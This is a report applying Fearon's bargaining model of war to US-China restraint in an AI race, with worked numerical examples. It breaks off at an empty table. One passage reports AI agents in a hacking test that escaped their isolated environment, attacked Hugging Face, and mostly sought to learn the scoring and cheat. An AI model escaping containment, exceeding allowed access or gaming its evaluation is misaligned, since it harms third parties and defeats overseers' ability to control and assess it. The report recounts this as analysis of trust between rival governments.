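# Mutual Optimism and Private Information as Causes of Failed Restraint in AI Rivalry

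## The bargaining model of war and its use for an AI race

In the study of war, two rivals are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. For example, one state might put its chances at 70 percent while its enemy puts its own at 60, or the two estimates might be 80 and 30. In both cases, at least one side must be overestimating its chances. Historians and political scientists have used the idea since the 1970s to explain why states fight over disputes they could have settled.

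The bargaining model of war may also help explain why rivals fail to restrain an AI race. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and some researchers fear that a hurried competition will end in loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside effective human direction, with catastrophic harm to all sides. Restraint (an agreed pause, cap or slowdown in AI development) would spare both states some of the expense and much of the danger. If they fail to agree on it, one possible reason is that each expects to win, or expects to keep its own systems under control. Scholars have worked out this argument in most detail for war, so looking at war first makes it easier to judge whether that reason is good enough.

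War is wasteful, so it is puzzling that states fight instead of settling beforehand. Suppose two states fight over a province and agree on a new border after two years. Both have lost lives and money. If they had agreed on the same border before fighting, both would have been better off.

### Blainey and Fearon on the causes of war

In *The Causes of War* (1973), a survey of about three hundred years of fighting, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that nations go to war when they disagree about which of them is stronger. According to a Hoover Institution review, he thought states could negotiate even over central interests if it was clear which was stronger, because the weaker side would give way. When each side thinks it is stronger, neither gives way, and they find out by fighting. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as saying that war "is a dispute about measurements". Peace returns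 once the belligerents roughly agree on the result. Blainey also concluded that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace better than an even balance does, which fits his thesis because both sides can most easily expect to win when power is evenly balanced.

Blainey counted more than armies as strength. He listed seven factors that go into a nation's estimate of it, including the likely behaviour of outside powers, the unity of each side at home, memories of earlier wars and the personalities of the leaders. Most of these are hard to measure and easy to judge in one's own favour. Blainey was most struck by how optimistic leaders tend to be at the start of a war. He thought war was highly likely if both sides expect an easy victory in a dispute over something vital, and unlikely if neither is confident or both foresee a long fight.

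In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the American political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of war has to show why two leaders who both know that war is costly cannot find a settlement that both prefer to it. Giving reasons why war might look attractive to a leader is not enough. Fearon showed with a few lines of algebra that such a settlement always exists under broad conditions, whereas many scholars had assumed that rational states can be deadlocked without one.

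Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A settlement gives A a share x and B the rest. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Fighting costs A cA and B cB, whoever wins. A can therefore expect p − cA from war, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. These amounts are their minimum demands in a settlement, since either side can fight instead. The two demands add up to 1 − cA − cB, which is less than 1, so the prize is large enough to satisfy both sides. Both will accept any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width, cA + cB, is the total loss the two sides avoid by not fighting.

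In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a university lecture, draws two consequences from the model. First, the existing border has no effect on whether a deal exists. If B is unhappy enough with the border to fight over it, A will always do better to concede what B needs than to defend it. Second, a side that is certain to lose can still bargain. If A is certain to win (p = 1), its minimum demand is 1 − cA, which is less than the whole prize because A would accept less to avoid fighting.

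Fearon noted that cA measures A's costs of war relative to what A could gain from it, so the same casualties count for less when the prize is greater. If both sides think the prize is enormous, their relative costs shrink towards zero, and so does the bargaining range.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, whatever the two sides believe about it. Second, leaders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, so they like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the two sides can divide the prize in any proportion.

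If a bargaining range nearly always exists, then war must come from something that keeps states from finding a deal inside it or from keeping the deal afterward. Fearon gave most weight to private information, which is anything one side knows about its strength, costs or beliefs that the other does not. Private information should be a serious obstacle mainly because states have an incentive to misrepresent it, by bluffing or concealing. Without that incentive, two states that would both gain from a settlement could tell each other what they know. But a state gets better terms if its rival thinks it is strong and stubborn, so it will claim to be both whether or not it is, and the rival will discount the claim.

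Fearon's other main obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and will want to. This can happen even when the two sides agree on every fact. If A is growing stronger, B can foresee that A will reopen any deal in ten years, and B may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

Fearon added a last possible cause of war, which is that some issues cannot be divided. For example, two princes cannot both sit on one throne. He accepted the logic but doubted its importance, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on a second issue, take turns or draw lots. He observed that Mafia bosses have apparently kept the peace by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

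Blainey's thesis fits this scheme only partly. If the two sides hold different estimates of p, their minimum demands rise, and the bargaining range can disappear. But Fearon pointed out that Blainey traced the false confidence to national moods and the evasion of reality, which is an explanation based on irrationality. Theorists dispute whether fully rational rivals could stay mutually optimistic. War also does not require disagreement about strength. Two states may agree on who would win while one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer over the issue. Preventive war even requires some agreement, since both sides have to see that power is shifting.

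### What an AI race would divide, and what it costs

The prize in a war is usually land, but in an AI race it is the position that the leading state would hold once its systems were far beyond its rival's: military advantage, wealth, and a large say in how everyone else uses the technology. Neither state can concede that position yet because neither has it, but the two can divide the means of reaching it and the proceeds. They could cap the computing power ("compute") that each uses to train a single system, and the caps could be unequal. One side could sell the other advanced chips, or withhold them. Each could promise the other a share of the income and the medical discoveries. Either could offer security guarantees, such as a promise not to use AI against the other's nuclear forces. Terms that favour A correspond to a high x, and terms that favour B to a low x.

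War in the bargaining model has two possible counterparts in an AI rivalry. One is the race itself, in which each side spends money and hurries to finish first, without fighting. The other is an attack on the rival's programme, by sabotage or a preventive strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that each country could hit the other's data centres, but that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The damage from such a conflict could exceed the value of the prize. In Fearon's terms, this makes the bargaining range very wide, and we should expect a lot of bargaining before either side chooses to attack.

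The race is the harder case, and it differs from war in one respect that the algebra does not show. War starts when talks break down, whereas a race is already under way and continues if they fail. No leader has to order it to continue, so a cabinet may never stop to consider whether it really wants to race.

Racing costs money and skilled labour, but it also has benefits. A state whose companies push ahead gets products, revenue and military tools along the way, and restraint would mean giving some of them up. Fearon could safely assume that states do not fight for pleasure, so cA and cB are positive. The parallel assumption may not hold for AI. Slantchev counts costly peace among the causes of war, because armed states have to pay for their defences year after year, and restraint in AI would also have running costs, in inspections and forgone benefits. From here on, therefore, cA and cB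 stand for net costs, meaning what racing costs a side beyond what restraint would cost it.

Fearon's model treats states A and B as single players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human capabilities, as a series of moves by two primary actors, the United States and China. This is a stronger simplification for AI than for war, because private companies build most of the leading systems and also race one another. A government that signed a treaty would have to make those companies comply with it.

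### What each side expects from racing

The biggest difference between an AI race and war is that an AI race may have no winner. In Fearon's model of war, one side always gets the prize. If an AI race ends in loss of control, neither side does, and each may be far worse off than if its rival had won. The following formula, devised for this report as an illustration, adds that possibility to Fearon's model.

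A values the race at (1 − rA)pA − rA·D − cA.

B values the race at (1 − rB)pB − rB·D − cB.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pA | A's estimate of its own chance of winning, provided that nobody loses control |
| rA | A's catastrophe estimate: the probability it gives to loss of control if the race goes on |
| D | The catastrophe cost: how far below zero a catastrophe leaves each side, in units of the prize |
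| cA | A's net cost of racing, in units of the prize |

B's symbols work the same way, so pB is B's estimate of its own chance of winning and need not equal 1 − pA. In A's view, the race ends without catastrophe with probability 1 − rA. A then has a chance pA of taking the whole prize, and the loser gets nothing. With probability rA, a catastrophe leaves A with −D. A bears the net cost in either case. For simplicity, a deal removes the danger entirely and gives the two sides shares that add up to 1. A deal acceptable to both sides exists if their values of racing sum to no more than 1.

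In the first case, the two sides share their estimates, so both believe in the same r and pB equals 1 − pA. With D at zero, A's minimum demand is (1 − r)p − cA and B's is (1 − r)(1 − p) − cB. These add up to 1 − r − cA − cB, so the bargaining range has width r + cA + cB, which is exactly r wider than in the model of war. The danger widens the range because, like the costs of fighting, it is a loss that both sides can expect and can avoid by making a deal.

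Suppose p is 0.6, r is 0.1, and each side's net cost is 0.05. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.49 to A and 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.31 to B. These demands add up to 0.80 of a prize worth 1, so both sides do better than racing under any settlement that gives A between 0.49 and 0.69. Now suppose a catastrophe also inflicts a loss on each side equal to the value of the prize, so that D is 1. The demands fall to 0.39 and 0.21, and the range doubles in width from 0.20 to 0.40. In general, the width is r(1 + 2D) + cA + cB, since a catastrophe destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of D on each side.

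With D at zero, a treaty that only reduces the danger from 0.10 to 0.04 leaves a surplus of 0.16 to share, instead of the 0.20 from a treaty that removes it. If both sides do better by racing than by restraint, there may be no puzzle about why they fail to agree. For example, suppose each side has a net cost of −0.04, meaning that it gains 0.04 from racing whoever wins, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05. Their demands then add up to 1.03, so no deal is possible even though neither side is mistaken about anything.

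A wide bargaining range also doesn't guarantee that both sides will prefer a given treaty to racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues from a model of rational states that if building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) carries a non-negligible probability of war, of an uncontrolled system or of political upheaval at home, then the United States and China would both prefer not to build it. For a state that is well ahead, a non-negligible probability is not enough to establish that preference. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning, a catastrophe estimate of 0.05 and a net cost of 0.05. If D is zero, racing is worth 0.71 to A, compared with 0.5 for a pause that splits the prize evenly. A prefers the pause only when D exceeds 4.2, meaning that it regards the catastrophe as more than four times as bad as victory is good. A government might well regard the end of its own country that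 way. If it does not, it could still accept restraint, but it would want more than half the prize.

### Other applications of Fearon to AI

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD (2025), used Fearon's two main explanations to argue that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. On private information, he pointed out that states can use satellites to count an adversary's tanks and roughly estimate the size of its data centres, but not to learn which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting AI is. He expected AI capabilities to become harder to assess as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, though a few well-placed spies would make this easier.

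He put more weight on commitment. He thought a country that alone built superintelligence would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. If its rivals foresaw this, they would have a self-interested reason to attack first. They would fear how the winner might use its position. If it could bind itself to share the gains and leave others alone, they would have no reason to risk a nuclear war.

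The better-than-even figure is one writer's opinion, and the essay has no formal model behind it. But it does point out that the state with a motive to strike is the one that expects to lose the race, since a state confident of winning has little reason to bomb anybody's data centres. Mutual optimism about the race could therefore make restraint harder to negotiate while making this kind of war less likely.

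In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the model to whether AI systems with roughly human-level power and conflicting goals would fight humanity. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of the resources, so a side with chance p of winning expects p(1 − d). This has the same form as the (1 − r)p above, except that d is the share certain to be destroyed and r is the chance of losing everything. He expected bargaining to fail because the parties would misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities could jump suddenly and upset any settlement, and because the two would lack focal points, the shared landmarks such as coastlines and cities by which human enemies limit their wars. Most of this has no bearing on a treaty between governments, but his point about measuring strength does. He noted that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice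 test into a chance of victory. Two governments could therefore look at the same published scores and each conclude that it is ahead.

Fearon has also written about the AGI race, as one of the six contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), prepared for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

### Can rivals share the prize?

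In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) doubted that the bargaining model fits a race for a powerful new technology, because the rewards may be inordinately large and may shift power between states all at once. They cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If that is the prize, they wrote, it makes little sense to view the outcome as bargaining over shares of a pie. In their own model, competitors do not bargain and choose only how much safety to give up for speed.

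Part of this objection is mistaken, because war in the bargaining model is also winner-take-all. In Slantchev's version, the victor takes the loser's entire territory. The two sides bargain over a settlement that replaces the contest, so they can still agree beforehand on unequal compute caps and a payment to even things out. In principle, they could even draw lots for the right to go first. An evenly matched race is also a coin toss, with an added danger of catastrophe, so a government unwilling to stake its security on drawing lots has at least as much reason to avoid the race.

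The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to hand over the 30 percent of the benefits it had promised. Fearon discussed the same problem with strategic territory. Ceding something like the Golan Heights changes who would win the next fight, and the recipient cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new position, which makes the territory look indivisible. He added that the problem leads to war only if even the smallest feasible transfer causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation of war and that scholars should see it as a commitment problem. States could trade chips and compute step by step because they come in small units. Permission to build the first superintelligence may be impossible to divide this way, and if so, the objection by Emery-Xu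 and colleagues still largely holds.

Even short of that, coarse terms can prevent a deal. In the earlier example, state A is well ahead, with a 0.8 chance of winning. If both sides accept that figure, along with a catastrophe estimate of 0.05, a net cost of 0.05 each and D at zero, racing is worth 0.71 to A and 0.14 to B. Any share for A between 0.71 and 0.86 would then suit both. But if the only treaty available is a pause worth 0.5 to each, B would sign and A would refuse. If B could add a trade concession worth 0.25, A would have 0.75 and B would have 0.25, and both would be better off than in the race. Without the concession, the race continues. An outsider who saw only the failed talks might well attribute the failure to overconfidence, even though the two sides agree on every number.

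Mutual optimism can destroy a deal whether or not the prize is divisible, because no division satisfies both sides when their minimum demands add up to more than 1. The claim that a shared estimate would rescue the deal does depend on divisibility, because without it the range of terms acceptable to both sides may contain no treaty that anyone could write. Bluffing is less of a problem when terms are fixed, since states usually exaggerate their strength to get a larger share, though a state may still exaggerate to make its rival give up.

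The two sides in the dispute over whether mutual optimism can be a rational cause of war differ in the same way. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) argue that it can in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, where they assume an infinitely divisible good and let one side choose how much to offer. Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay, who dispute this, take the terms of peace as given from outside the model, so they do not need the good to be divisible.

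## When both sides expect to win

The simplest case leaves out loss of control, so r is zero for both sides, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 of the prize. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 0.6 chance. A will therefore accept no less than 0.65 in a deal, and B no less than 0.55. These demands add up to 1.20, but the prize is worth only 1, so no division satisfies both.

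If the two sides instead agree that A has a 0.55 chance and B has 0.45, their demands fall to 0.50 and 0.40, which add up to 0.90. Any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.60 is then better for both than racing. Only the beliefs have changed, not the prize or the costs. The shared estimate doesn't have to be right. If both sides wrongly put A's chance at 0.9, A would demand 0.85 and B 0.05, and they could still settle, though B would get less than it could have held out for.

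Talks can also fail when only one side expects to win. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.35. B expects to lose, but it rates its chance higher than the 0.2 that A gives it. Their demands are 0.75 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05, so there is still no deal. A government could admit that it is behind and still be too optimistic to accept what its rival would offer.

A little mutual optimism does not prevent a deal. If the two sides estimate their chances of winning at 0.55 and 0.50, their demands add up to 0.95 and a deal exists. A deal becomes impossible when the excess optimism, pA + pB − 1, is greater than the combined cost of racing, cA + cB. War is so destructive that enemies can disagree widely about the odds and still prefer to settle. An AI race costs much less, at least if nobody loses control, so a fairly small disagreement could rule out a deal.

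To estimate its chance of winning, a government has to judge who leads now, whether that lead will last, and whether arriving first brings lasting dominance. Rivals can agree on one of these questions and still be mutually optimistic because they disagree on another. For example, both might accept that A leads today, but A thinks a leader has a 0.8 chance of staying in front and B thinks the chance is only 0.5. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5, so they are as far apart as in the first example.

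### Who leads now

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how far China trails the United States on a given day by counting back to the last time the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

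Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag is a rough proxy for the national gap.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a narrower ability, hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, reports how models did on 70 short security tasks and in simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. It cautioned that the new results don't show how models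 compare on other abilities, and that its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly.

Different tests can give different gaps for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on AISI's short tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind on its own benchmarks. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking.

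Other analysts measure the gap as a percentage of performance, which makes it look much smaller. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" when Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

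Epoch's four-month lag for China corresponds to 8 points on its index, on which the leading models scored a little over 150 at the end of 2025. The gap is about 5 percent of the leaders' score, and roughly the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. From these figures, an official in Beijing could sincerely report that China has almost caught up, and an official in Washington that China is a product generation behind.

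Even the estimate of how many months Chinese models trail American ones depends on how an analyst compares them. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models weeks or months apart and that two models rarely have identical scores. An analyst therefore has to match the Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. The measured gap also depends on the date. By late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best public American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese one scored 47, after new American releases and a change in how the index works.

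The published figures don't show who is ahead in unreleased systems, because Epoch and AISI date a model's abilities from its release. Suppose that American companies keep a finished model for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies keep theirs for one. A gap of seven months between releases would then be a gap of ten months between the systems themselves. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the gap between systems would be shorter than seven months. Each government can ask its own companies about their unreleased systems, but it has to guess what the other side has. The two governments could therefore accept all the published figures and still disagree about who leads.

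### Whether a lead lasts

The American lead in AI models has been about half a year to a year for most of the period since 2023, and each side can find encouragement in that. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and its models are six and a half months ahead. An American optimist can argue that China has never overtaken the United States and lacks the chips to do it, while a Chinese optimist can reply that 16 times the computing power has given the Americans a lead of only half a year.

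The American case is stronger if China keeps up mainly by following. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. They can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copy methods that American laboratories have shown to work, and obtain American chips. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

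The United States has been trying to take away some of the means Chinese AI companies use to keep up. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, that Zhipu allegedly delayed releases as a result, and that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. It suggests the gap between American and Chinese companies could grow to nine months. A follower also can't take the lead just by copying the leader.

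But a follower may not need to copy forever. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Theft could also help followers. In the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cited a finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state hackers. He concluded that other states would not be far behind even if the United States kept its lead. Chinese models are also often cheaper to use, which matters if the winner is the country that uses AI most widely. In a test described in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), building the same online coffee shop cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

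The past gap is also a poor guide to what would happen if AI systems took over most AI research. A six-month lead could grow quickly if each improvement made the next one come faster, or the follower might catch up if improvements became harder to find. Two governments that disagree about which is more likely can read the same history and reach opposite forecasts, and they have no past case to check those forecasts against.

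Confidence in a lasting lead doesn't always make a country race harder. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down too, so the United States could probably regulate its companies without losing its lead. A government that believed this might restrain itself without an agreement, but it would also have less reason to offer China anything in exchange for one.

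### Whether arriving first brings dominance

Fearon, whose bargaining model is the source of the arithmetic, doubts that reaching AGI first would bring military dominance over another nuclear power. In his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a far larger economy, but it can't safely invade North Korea and hasn't been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks that AGI might likewise make a country far richer and better armed without giving it much ability to conquer a nuclear rival.

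He compared war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of escalation. A weaker state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one.

To escape this situation, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon could not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A rival could overwhelm a missile shield with hard-to-track missiles or smuggle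 bombs past it. Fearon noted that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of a nuclear-powered torpedo.

He conceded that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory and might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepted that something close to mass mind control would overturn his argument, but he thought it fanciful. He argued that we can't usefully discuss policy if we may credit AGI with any power that the laws of physics permit.

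*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out, and later questions, the case that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. On this argument, AGI would automate most or all labour, and large groups of AI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress, which would lead to military superiority. If AI also accelerated AI research, the leader could pull away before others had time to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 forecast that the free world's survival would be at stake.

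Much of this dispute is about speed. Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, and a sudden enough jump in AI might not leave the rival that time. But Fearon replies that the leader needs time too, because a brilliant weapon design is no use until people have built factories, made the weapon and trained forces to use it. Anyone who predicts dominance has to explain how a state would do all this within a lead of months, against an opponent that already has nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of the case for dominance doesn't explain this, and offers only a general expectation that technological superiority turns into military superiority. Fearon therefore has the better argument about conquest. He says less about commercial dominance, or about what the leader could do to states without nuclear weapons.

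Two sides can fail to reach a deal even if they agree about who is likely to arrive first, because they may disagree about whether arriving first brings dominance. Suppose both give A a 0.8 chance of arriving first. A thinks that arriving first settles everything, so it expects to win with probability 0.8. B thinks there is an even chance that arriving first settles nothing, in which case it expects a 0.6 chance of coming out ahead by using the technology better. B therefore puts its overall chance at half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6, or 0.4. With costs of 0.05 each, A will accept no less than 0.75 of the total and B no less than 0.35. These demands add up to 1.10, so no division can satisfy both.

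B's view is plausible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, suggested that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expected China to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private company.

Beliefs about dominance also affect how much governments value victory. Suppose both governments accepted Fearon's argument and decided that the prize was only a fifth as large as they had thought. If racing still cost the same amount of money, each side's cost would rise from 0.05 to 0.25 of the prize. With the original estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, the demands would fall to 0.45 and 0.35, so a deal would be possible even though both sides were as optimistic as before. Convincing governments that victory is worth less could therefore help restraint as much as convincing them that they are less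 likely to win.

### Would a faster race be clearer?

If rivals overrate their chances because they can't see each other's capabilities, it matters how long the confusion lasts. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in her essay in the same volume that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states miscalculate because they can't tell what their rivals can do or intend to do. She compared this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Like Delaney, she thought a rival's progress in AI is hard to observe from outside.

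Kreps concluded that a quicker and more open move to AGI could be safer. It would shorten the period of guesswork, and AGI systems could later help governments simulate crises and foresee how a rival would interpret their actions. She assumed that governments could see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. She also recognised that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

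Brundage feared the speed itself, arguing that companies in a hurry cut corners. He pointed out that outside testing of new models now took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Speed also gives governments less time to work out what is happening. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and build diplomatic contacts, but the balance in AI could change within weeks. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might strike on incomplete information.

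Their timelines explain part of the disagreement. Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long time for false confidence to build up. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timeline, hurrying would shorten the ambiguous period only slightly and would use up time that governments need to negotiate.

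Kreps's argument also fits the danger of war better than the problem of restraint. The arrival of AGI might show which side was ahead, but by then it would be too late to agree on a pause before building it. The openness she proposes could help earlier. If the United States and China could see each other's progress, their estimates of their chances of winning might move closer together, however fast they were developing AI. Racing faster in secret may leave those estimates just as far apart, with less time to find out who is ahead.

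## When both sides expect to keep AI under control

A government that fears a race could end in catastrophe values racing less, so it will accept less in a deal. Confidence that AI will stay under control should therefore make restraint harder to negotiate. How much harder depends on which of three easily confused beliefs the government holds. It might think that advanced AI is controllable whoever builds it. It might think this and also expect to win the race. Or it might trust its own engineers to control AI but not its rival's. The numbers below are this report's own illustrations, not estimates from the literature.

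### When both sides think the danger is small

Suppose both sides agree on the odds of winning, and racing has a net cost of 0.05 to each. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 and D is zero, the bargaining range is 0.30 wide. If they come to believe that AI is perfectly controllable, the range narrows to 0.10 but does not close, because racing still has a net cost to each side.

The range can close if the race also creates something valuable that the two sides would forgo by pausing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list the benefits its supporters hope to get from AGI: faster economic growth, cures for diseases, longer lives and better decisions. Supporters say that if AGI will bring these benefits, it is better to have them sooner.

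Let g be the value of what a pause would give up, in units of the prize. The winner collects this value along with the prize, and a catastrophe destroys both. When D is zero, the two minimum demands add up to (1 − r)(1 + g) − 0.10. No deal is possible if g exceeds 0.10 when r is zero, or 0.375 when r is 0.2. If r is 0.2 and D is 1, the threshold rises to 0.875.

When both governments expect to keep AI under control, they already share an estimate of the danger. The lack of a deal is therefore not a failure of negotiation, and bringing their estimates together would not produce a deal. If the shared estimate is too low, both governments are making the same mistake, and neither has a reason to point it out to the other.

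A shared error about control is much more dangerous than a shared error about who will win, which only reduces one side's share. If both sides underestimate the risk of losing control, they may race into a catastrophe. The error may also be hard to discover in time. A race may show who is ahead, but a government that puts the risk at zero might see no evidence against that estimate until control has failed.

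Supporters of racing also argue that a pause would remove less of the danger than it seems to. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) may depend on having more capable systems to study. Those systems might later do some of the research themselves. If so, a pause would delay both the danger and the research meant to reduce it.

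This argument is plausible for some kinds of research, but it doesn't show that racing is the best way to get the capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing means giving up some safety for speed. They also point out that alignment wouldn't remove every danger. Competition might lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that each do what their users want, until nobody could regain control. So even a government that correctly expects its engineers to align AI could be wrong to expect that it will stay in control.

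### Low fear and high hopes of winning

The two governments that put their own chances of winning at 0.7 and 0.6 had no deal available when the danger was zero. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.05, with D still at zero, A demands 0.615 and B demands 0.52. These demands add up to 1.135, so the governments still can't settle. If both put the chance at 0.2, the demands fall to 0.51 and 0.43, which add up to 0.94. A deal becomes possible once the chance of catastrophe, r, passes about 15.4 percent, even though neither government has become less optimistic about winning.

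Low fear of a catastrophe prevents a settlement only when both governments are also optimistic about winning. They could settle at any level of danger if they agreed on the odds of winning, or despite their optimism if they feared a catastrophe enough. A diplomat who can't persuade either government that it might lose could therefore try to persuade both that winning is dangerous.

The 15.4 percent threshold assumes that D is zero, meaning that a catastrophe is no worse for a government than losing the race, which is hard to believe of human extinction. The threshold falls to 6.1 percent if D is 1 and to 1.8 percent if D is 5. In theory, then, two optimistic governments that dread a catastrophe could reach a deal even if they think a catastrophe is quite unlikely. This assumes that they multiply a small probability by a large loss, as the formula does. A government that ignores unlikely dangers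 would behave as if r were zero.

Fear on one side can be enough to make a deal possible. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 while B still puts it at 0.05, and D is zero. A then demands at least 0.44 and B at least 0.52. These add up to 0.96, which is less than 1, so a deal exists. But A's fear has lowered its minimum demand from 0.615, so B could hold out for as much as 0.56. If B saw no danger at all, a deal would be possible only if A put the chance of catastrophe above 0.286.

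The more worried government may therefore provide most of the safety that both enjoy. Explaining its fears to the other side may help the two reach a deal, but it also reveals how little the worried government would accept.

### Trusting one's own controls but not the rival's

So far the danger has been assumed to be the same whoever wins. But a government may think that its own laboratories would keep AI under control and that its rival's would not. It may have grounds for this belief, because it can order changes at home but may hear about its rival's safety work only when something goes wrong.

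For example, in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech news site SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. An official in Beijing could conclude that American companies can't control what they build, and trust the Chinese side more. An official in Washington could also come to trust their own side more, because OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate and the official doubts that a Chinese company would have done the same.

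To see what this belief does, let a be the chance of catastrophe if a state wins the race itself, and let b be the chance if its rival wins. In the state's view, racing is worth

p(1 − a) − paD − (1 − p)bD − c.

This is the earlier formula if a and b are equal. Suppose that if the state stands aside while its rival continues, the rival is certain to win. The state then saves the cost of racing, but a catastrophe in the rival's laboratories would harm it too, so standing aside is worth −bD. The gain from racing against a racing rival is the difference between the two:

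p[(1 − a) + (b − a)D] − c.

The table gives the results for an even chance of winning, a net cost of 0.05 and a D of 2.

| Danger if the state wins (a) | Danger if its rival wins (b) | Gain from racing against a racing rival | Minimum demand in an enforceable pact |
|---|---|---|---|
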